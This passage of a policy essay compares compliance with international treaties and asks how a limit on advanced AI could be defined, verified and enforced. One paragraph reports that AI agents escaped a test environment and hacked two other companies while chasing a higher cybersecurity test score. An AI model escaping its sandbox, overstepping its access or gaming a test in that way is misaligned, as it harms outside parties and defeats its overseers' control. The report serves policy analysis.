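Lenient treatment also encourages governments to report their own breaches. In 2009 Russia broke the Protocol by selling 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. Russia reported the sale and tightened its controls, and the parties closed the case without a penalty (UNEP, *Decision XXIII/27*). This approach suits a government that admits the problem and wants help. It has achieved much less with HFC-23, where governments dispute what the evidence shows.

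### Syria, Iran and North Korea

The other parties could tolerate a five-year delay because CFCs damage the ozone layer slowly and Russia gained no power over other countries by making them. Violations of weapons treaties are more urgent, and the violator usually wants something money cannot easily replace.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. The situation changed only when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let in OPCW teams,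 which began with a list of more than 100 suspected sites.

Iran's case more closely resembled the bargain with Russia. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and UN sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and its enrichment level to 3.67 per cent in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. The 2026 attack and the debate in Iran's parliament about leaving the NPT came later.

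North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first gave notice in 1993 but suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two power stations. That deal broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite some of the heaviest sanctions the UN has imposed.

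Complying with the economic regimes means giving up growth, whereas Iran and North Korea lost growth because sanctions for their violations cut them off from trade and finance. Both accepted that loss for years, so a government that believes its survival is at stake may not respond to economic penalties of any realistic size.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Members of the tuna commission ICCAT set bluefin quotas for the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean far above what scientists advised, and their fleets then exceeded those quotas. For 2007, scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes. The commission allowed 29,500, and scientists estimated that the fleets caught about 61,000.

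| Year | Quota for eastern bluefin (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 |
| 2008 | 28,500 |
| 2009 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 13,500 |
| 2011–2012 | 12,900 |
| 2018 | 28,200 |
| 2020–2022 | 36,000 |
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 |
| 2026–2028 | 48,403 |

In November 2008 ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, planned a bluefin quota of 19,950 tonnes for 2010, according to EUbusiness (2008). A year later it cut that figure by a third. RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota* reported that members had failed to agree on a complete ban and had shortened the season for purse seiners by a month.

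Between those two meetings, Monaco had proposed banning international trade in bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Japan bought most of the catch, so a ban would have closed the fishery's main market. The proposal was still pending when ICCAT met in November 2009. Its members could have lost control of the fishery altogether, and small quotas seemed better to them than none. Governments rejected the proposal in March 2010.

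The quotas also became easier to enforce. Most of the fish pass from a limited number of large purse seiners to cages, where farms fatten them for sale, so officials can concentrate on a few places. ICCAT extended its paperwork to follow every consignment from the catch to the final buyer, put observers on the purse seiners and made governments reduce their fleets. An unusually large number of fish hatching in 2003, before any of the cuts, also helped the stock recover. Nobody can therefore say exactly how much the smaller quotas contributed to the recovery.

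Between 2009 and 2017, the fleets gave up roughly 110,000 tonnes compared with the 2008 quota. Larger quotas have since made up about three-quarters of that loss, and at the present level they will make up the rest during 2028, almost 20 years after the first cut. This comparison understates the benefit of the cuts, because the stock might well have collapsed if fishing had continued at the 2008 quota.

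Since 2022 ICCAT has used a "management procedure", which fixes in advance how large a catch to allow at a given stock level. SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* explains that this is meant to avoid long arguments when a stock is in trouble. Members still bargain, and ICCAT (2025) reported "long and intense discussions" before they accepted new national shares and the present quota, which is 19.3 per cent higher than the last. Full assessments of the stock are also less frequent now, with the next due in 2026 or 2027 according to ICCAT, so an error in the formula could go unnoticed for longer.

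### How one country's delay spread through Basel III

The Basel Committee completed most of its response to the 2008 crisis in 2017. In 2019 it finished the remaining rules, which set the capital a bank must hold against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives it trades. Members agreed to apply these rules from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

The United States did not publish a proposal until July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It would have raised capital requirements by about 19 per cent for the largest banks and about 16 per cent across all the banks affected. An industry group's "Stop Basel Endgame" campaign warned that banks would make fewer mortgages, car loans and small-business loans, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Banks Are Worried About the Basel III Endgame*. When regulators cut the proposed increase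 by about half in September 2024, the law professor Jeremy Kress called it "a nearly complete surrender to the banking industry" in Axios' *Behind Wall Street’s big win with regulators* (2024).

The retreat went further in March 2026, when Federal Reserve staff set out a new plan in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). Its Basel rules would raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.4 per cent, but a smaller surcharge on the biggest banks would lower them by 3.8 per cent. These changes and those to the yearly stress tests would together cut requirements by 4.8 per cent. A large bank that must hold $100 billion of capital today would have needed about $119 billion under the 2023 proposal and would need about $95 billion under the new one.

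Aiken and colleagues defend the cut by arguing that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis and that excessive requirements may have pushed lending to firms that banking rules don't cover. These are reasonable arguments for lower requirements in general, but not for the United States being years late in applying standards it helped to write.

The delay made the trading rules more expensive for everyone else. Suppose the new rules raise the capital that a French bank needs for its derivatives business from $1 billion to $1.3 billion, and shareholders' money costs the bank 8 percentage points more a year than borrowed money. The increase then costs the bank $24 million a year. If every bank faces the same increase, they can pass most of the cost on to customers through slightly higher prices, but if American banks are exempt, the French bank has to absorb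 the $24 million or lose customers to New York. Each additional country that delays the rules gives the French bank more competitors without this cost.

British regulators announced in January 2025 that they would delay the whole package until January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about other countries' plans, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026). They later moved the rules for trading models to January 2028, and in June 2026 they proposed softening them to match other countries' rules, according to the Bank of England.

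The EU postponed its trading rules twice, from January 2025 to January 2027, and then had no legal power to postpone them again. In June 2026 it decided to let the rules take effect on time, so European banks will have to run the new calculations, but to cancel any resulting increase in their capital requirements until the end of 2029. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) names uncertainty and divergence in the United States as the main concern. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Commission also planned to start work on permanent changes.

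The EU delayed only the part of Basel III that covers business in which American banks compete directly. It has applied all the other Basel III standards since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Those standards mostly concern ordinary lending, where a customer in Lyon cannot easily borrow from a bank in Ohio. This difference suggests that the fear of losing business was real, although bank lobbying alone could explain the European delays.

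Canada and Japan introduced the trading rules without waiting, so a large country's delay does not force others to delay too, though it does keep up the pressure on them. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Canadian bank BMO and the Swiss bank UBS, which already follow the new rules, thought their regulators might still adopt softer American ones.

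On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel III capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). In June, American banking and housing groups had asked for the rules to start no earlier than 2028, at least five years after the date the Basel members had last agreed (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026).

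### Leaving and objecting

Governments made no binding promise under Basel, so one that no longer wants to comply doesn't have to withdraw. Under a treaty, it would have to violate the agreement or leave.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said in December 2011 that compliance would mean spending C$14 billion on foreign credits. The price of credits collapsed during 2012, so compliance would probably have cost far less. The withdrawal took effect a year after Canada gave notice, 16 days before the commitment period ended.

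Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus another 30 per cent, in the next period. But no country had to accept a target for that period, so the penalty could only hurt governments that chose to accept one.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it, yet the United States has left it twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement barred him from giving notice until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect a year after that, the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Because of this long wait, the United States was out for only about three and a half months before his successor rejoined, within weeks of taking office. The second withdrawal required only a year's notice and took effect in January 2026.

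The whaling convention of 1946 lets a member reject a single rule without leaving. Any government that objects to a new rule within 90 days is exempt from it. When the members voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still legally hunts several hundred minke whales a year. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection when the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under an exemption for scientific research until it left the convention in 2019. Since then it has hunted only in its own waters and killed fewer whales than it did as a member.

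### Easy and hard exits

Some governments may join an agreement only if they can leave it easily. Suppose limiting a technology would bring a country benefits of $3 billion a year. The limit would probably cost $2 billion a year, but there is a one-in-ten chance that substitutes for the technology fail and the cost is $20 billion a year. If the country can never leave, the expected cost is $3.8 billion a year, and it should stay out. If it can leave as soon as it learns that the cost is high, its expected gain is $0.9 billion a year, and it should join. Requiring a year's notice would add a one-time expected loss of $1.7 billion, which two years of expected gains would offset.

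The same clause makes the agreement worth less to the other members. A firm will hesitate to build a factory for substitutes if the rules that create its market could lapse in a year. One country's departure also raises the others' costs, as the American delay did in banking, so several members may leave one after another.

One compromise is a waiting period before withdrawal. It gives the government time to reconsider and other countries time to respond, so it has to be longer where a country could gain a decisive lead quickly. The NPT requires only three months' notice, which is far too short for such cases.

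North Korea is the only country that has left the NPT, and no country has left the Montreal Protocol, though doing so requires only a year's notice. The legal terms of exit may therefore matter less than what a country loses by leaving. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would face limits on trade in the chemicals it controls, and a developing country would also lose its funding under the treaty. Canada, by contrast, lost little except some goodwill when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

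### Yearly costs and unseen dangers

Most governments that weakened or left the economic regimes faced similar pressure. Their firms and workers felt the cost of the limits every year, but nobody could see the harm the limits prevented. This pattern also shaped banking policy. American regulators proposed higher capital requirements in 2023, after several banks failed, but by 2026 they were proposing to cut them.

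A government that loosens the rules is also unlikely to learn quickly that it has made a mistake. Suppose a cut in banks' capital requirements raises the chance of a banking crisis from 2 to 3 per cent a year. The chance of a decade without a crisis then falls from 82 to 74 per cent, so the people who argued for the cut will probably seem to have been right, even though the annual risk has risen by half.

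Bluefin fishing was different because ICCAT's scientists could estimate the damage and the fleets faced a large loss within months from a trade ban. The weapons cases differ more. North Korea was still aware of the danger of war when it left the NPT, and it seems to have concluded that a bomb would keep it safer than the treaty would.

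## AI: the growth at stake and who would have to agree

CFCs and bluefin tuna were small parts of any economy, so governments could limit them without asking how fast the whole economy would grow. For AI, the effect on overall growth is the main question. Published scenarios of how much output AI would add after ten years differ by a factor of more than thirty.

### How much growth

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies four estimates: the share of work in the American economy that AI can help with (about 20 per cent), the share of that work for which firms will find AI worth using within ten years (23 per cent), the reduction in labour costs on those tasks (27 per cent), and labour's share of the tasks' total cost (57 per cent). The result is a gain of about 0.7 per cent in productivity, meaning output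 from a given amount of labour and capital. According to Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but maintained that firms were slow to adopt AI in production.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer evidence and gets 20 per cent. In its experiments, AI made consultants, data analysts and managers about 81 per cent more productive. The paper assumes that better models will cut the time per task by a further 8 per cent a year, which raises the gain to 175 per cent after five years, halfway through the decade. It also assumes that firms will use AI for every task it can help with.

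The 20 per cent gain would shrink to 4.6 per cent if firms used AI for only 23 per cent of suitable tasks, as Acemoglu supposed. The formula also works best for small changes. When a worker becomes 2.75 times as productive, output per hour rises by 175 per cent, but the labour cost of a task falls by only 64 per cent. Using 64 per cent in the formula instead of 175 lowers the gain to about 7 per cent, even if every firm adopts AI. The gain would reach 20 per cent only if customers bought much more of the work that had become cheap.

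*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several other forecasts. Its low scenario uses Acemoglu's GDP estimates, which are higher than his productivity estimates because firms would also invest more.

| Scenario | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.25% |
| Goldman Sachs, widespread adoption | 7% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% |
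| Growth rising steadily to 18 per cent a year by 2045 | about 43% |

In the last scenario, world output in 2045 would be more than four times what it would be if present trends continued. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent a year by the end of this decade.

Forecasts this high require AI to speed up invention as well as ordinary work. The main counterargument is that growth would be held back by "weak links", the steps that AI cannot speed up. If AI cut the laboratory stage of a new drug from five years to almost nothing, but clinical trials still took seven, the drug would take about seven years instead of twelve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links slow growth even when AI can automate research. It also cites a model in which growth still accelerates without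 limit if automation spreads fast enough.

Past data cannot settle how much AI will add to growth because, as *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) points out, they mostly treat AI as ordinary information technology. Slow adoption makes the lower estimates more plausible for the next few years, but they are a poor basis for judging what a permanent limit would cost.

### Halting new models and withdrawing old ones

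A government could stop companies from training more capable models and still let everyone use the existing ones. That would give up almost none of the gain Acemoglu estimated, because he measured the benefits of tools available by 2023. *Scaling Laws* attributes about 9 of its 20 percentage points to the models tested in its experiments and the other 11 to later improvements, so a halt would give up 11 points, and withdrawing the existing models as well would give up all 20. Models have improved since those experiments, so a halt now would give up less.

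Withdrawing AI already in use would reduce output at once, and firms that had reorganised around it would have to hire or retrain people. Halting the development of better models would mostly take away benefits nobody has yet, such as getting a cancer drug sooner. Voters might hardly notice that loss, but investors who had paid for new data centres would notice straight away. If better models would have sped up research, the halt would also lower the growth rate, and the loss would compound.

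It may no longer be possible to withdraw some models. Several companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, keep what it has gained and face no further risk.

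It should continue as long as

g ÷ δ > v(c)

Here g is the growth from AI, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. The left side is 10, so society should start using AI. But v rises as people get richer, because extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using it when v reaches 10.

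How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ), which in this model means how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as income rises. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. So v is 6 now and reaches 10 when c is 11 ÷ 7, or 1.57. Consumption reaches that level in about four and a half years.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
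|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A modest change in how people value money thus determines whether they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or stop within a few years.

Under the same rule, AI is worth using only if its annual risk is at most g ÷ 6. That limit is 1.7 per cent if AI adds 10 percentage points to growth, and 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000, if it adds 0.12 points, as in the low scenario above. People who expect little growth from AI should therefore tolerate less danger from it, but many of them oppose restrictions on AI because they expect a weak technology to be safe.

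Jones points out that better medicine could make people willing to accept a higher extinction risk from AI. If AI halved a death rate of 1 per cent a year, life expectancy in a simple model would rise from 100 years to 200. People who cared only about living longer would then accept any one-off extinction risk below 50 per cent. Those who also care about future generations would accept a much lower risk.

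Another objection is that δ is unknown and unlikely to be constant. The risk may be greatest when the first very capable systems appear, and safety research may reduce it. If so, pausing for that research could be better than continuing or stopping for good. Jones took this up in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), noting that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

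The model's biggest gap, when applied to a treaty, is that it has only one decision-maker. Suppose γ is 2 and a second country consumes half as much per person as the first. If AI makes both countries grow equally fast, the poorer country should keep using it for about 11 years, while the richer one would want to stop after four and a half. The richer country would still bear the risk during the extra years.

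### Who would have to agree

A handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some way behind. An agreement on the most advanced models could therefore begin with two governments and fewer than a dozen firms, a much smaller group than the Montreal Protocol needed.

Those companies depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands more influence than most countries that have AI companies of their own. But a limit on training would cost the chip makers sales, and unlike DuPont, which had a substitute for CFCs, they have no alternative product to sell.

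The United States already uses this supply chain against China. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was developing its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the threat to withhold chips will become less effective.

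Chip controls also make it harder for China to believe that a proposed limit is about safety. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls, open models and the choice of participants among the issues the two sides still have to settle. At their previous talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

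Most other countries cannot train a leading model, so an agreement could start without them, but they could later undermine it by hosting data centres for firms trying to avoid the limit. Many hope that AI will help them catch up with rich countries, and they will want access or payment before they accept a limit set by others. China is already competing for their support, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. That same summer the UN brought all 193 member states together for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

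### Dasdan's comparison with weapons treaties

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and judges it less favourable for agreement in most respects.

| | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Motives for developing it | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
| Separating civilian uses | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
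| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons only | Materials are observable | Hard for software, easier for large computing sites |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for leading models, lower for copies |
| Time to reach a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

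Dasdan considers the overlap between civilian and military uses the biggest obstacle, because a country could not restrict military AI without restricting its economy too. Vaynman and Volpe similarly expect military AI to fall into their dead zone.

Dasdan acknowledges that the table's entries are one person's judgments, and some are open to challenge. The last row compares the decades earlier treaties took with a guess about a period that isn't over. Civilian uses of AI may also be easier to separate at the training stage than the table suggests, since few businesses need to train a model larger than any that exists.

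Dasdan also grades five conditions from low to extreme, gives each grade a value of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and calls the geometric mean of the five values a "Tragedy Index". AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs each score 1,000.

That lead depends on two debatable grades. Dasdan grades the number of actors "high" because the count includes universities, users and open-source developers. If only the leading developers matter, "low" is more reasonable. Dasdan considers enforcement infeasible by existing means, but concedes that large computing sites are partly visible. If enforcement is merely very difficult, its grade falls from "extreme" to "high". With both changes, AI scores exactly 1,000. The index is also a weak guide to whether a problem can be solved, since deposit insurance largely ended bank runs by ordinary savers.

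A more important uncertainty is whether AI development is a prisoners' dilemma at all. Dasdan argues informally that each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, but cites researchers who think many developers would restrain themselves if they could be sure their rivals would too. If those researchers are right, reliable information about rivals might be nearly enough to secure restraint, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma a treaty would also need penalties or payments.

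### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

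The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to slow down. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

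In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Whatever the suit's merits, competitors who agree to hold back better products look much like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Government rules would largely avoid this problem.

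In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI, the first in two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At their Washington summit in September, they agreed that the dialogue would meet by November and that a direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In July's break-in, for example, an American company's systems attacked other companies, and neither government has said whether it would have to tell the other about a similar incident.

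Bessent expected the November talks in Shenzhen to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower result, that Trump and Xi had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it does not limit how capable AI may become, and almost no outsider could check whether it is being followed.

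At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

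On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Negotiators took two and a half years to get from a framework convention to the Montreal Protocol, and they had an agreed list of chemicals to limit.

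### The case against a limit

Bessent argued that America's technological lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a joint limit, which would restrain China too, provided each side could detect cheating before it mattered. A joint halt might also preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse.

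A halt would also delay medical progress. If better models would bring forward treatments that save 500,000 lives a year, a two-year halt would lead to a million more deaths. That is about one in 8,000 people alive today, so the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Opponents can fairly reply that the patients are real and that nobody can show that a halt would reduce the risk by even that much.

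Some critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. A cap on new models would stop newcomers from overtaking them, and strict rules on published weights would remove cheaper rivals. A separate letter in July defended open models, and Anthropic did not sign it, according to Willison. Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output) but said that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models. A company can sincerely fear its technology and still profit from rules against its rivals, so its motives are weak evidence of whether the rules are needed.

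The deepest disagreement is over the size of the danger. July's break-in showed that a company could lose control of its own systems, but it is very indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. In Jones's model with γ at 2, reducing the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent extends the use of AI from four and a half years to almost 27. Two governments that agreed on everything else in the model could therefore still differ by more than two decades about when to stop using AI.

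## AI: how a limit would be defined, checked, paid for and ended

Even if two governments agreed on when to stop, they would still have to tell companies what they may no longer do. The fullest draft agreement so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task) a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt that could last for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist yet, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

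Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, names the draft as a possible model for a slowdown deal with China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay that Lifland quotes.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The draft relies on compute thresholds, which limit the amount of calculation used to train a model. It counts calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

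| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declare code and data, use only listed techniques, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The commentary on the draft describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article. The difference would matter a good deal to a university laboratory.

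The upper limit is below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The agreement's technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Under the draft, the economy would therefore keep most of the output that existing AI provides but lose what later models would add.

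Scher and colleagues warn that this works only if governments act before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research on its own. After that, an agreement would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires more intrusive checks. The leading companies already use their models for part of this research, so a government that adopted the draft today would probably need some of those controls.

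The draft would also give members 120 days to move large chip clusters into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The rule would cover every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would list the type, number and location of the chips, update the list every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would still count until someone certified their destruction.

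The figure of 16 chips fits the training limits because an unregistered cluster could exceed the upper limit only very slowly. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

Outsiders would face harsher treatment than under any of the economic regimes. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let members refuse to buy an outsider's refrigerators but did not provide for attacks on the factories that made them. Under an AI limit, only members could own or run large numbers of AI chips, and they would refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to anyone else. They could add sanctions and visa bans and, if a state persisted, disrupt its AI projects. According to the commentary, chips are easier to destroy when they are in a few known places.

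The United States and China would be the founding members of the executive council, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which international inspectors visit its nuclear plants although it is not a party to the NPT.

### Why compute thresholds wear out

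Unlike a ban on CFC-11, which covers the same molecule every year, a compute threshold limits an input to AI, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

If the compute needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 3 × 10²³ next year and 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it in about a week on 16 chips without telling an inspector. If plutonium followed the same trend, the amount that inspectors treat as enough for a first bomb would fall from 8 kilograms to about 100 grams in four years.

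Governments can lower the threshold, and the draft lets the head of the technical body lower it immediately for 30 days. But each reduction brings more companies and laboratories under inspection, and eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to matter. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

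The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which is probably its hardest provision to accept. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban but see no alternative, because companies could otherwise use better methods to offset a limit on computation. They expect monitoring to rely on interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. But violations could be hard to detect, because a new training method may fit on a few pages and a researcher can work on one without a large computing cluster.

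Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that new laws assumed bigger training runs were the main route to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Events in 2026 have supported the warning. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a trigger for their rules on advanced AI. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than that, often far less. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic has been asking legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

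### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of how much computation its training used. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

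If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The perplexity would be the same if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use the measure for shared safety standards. Under his plan, developers would agree on limits and not cross one until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter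 than people AI can get*, 2026).

Better pretraining methods would not weaken a limit on perplexity in the same way they weaken a compute threshold, because they lower perplexity too. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not saturate as most tests do.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from his article, show OpenAI's loss beside a score that Anthropic compiles from many tests.

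| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

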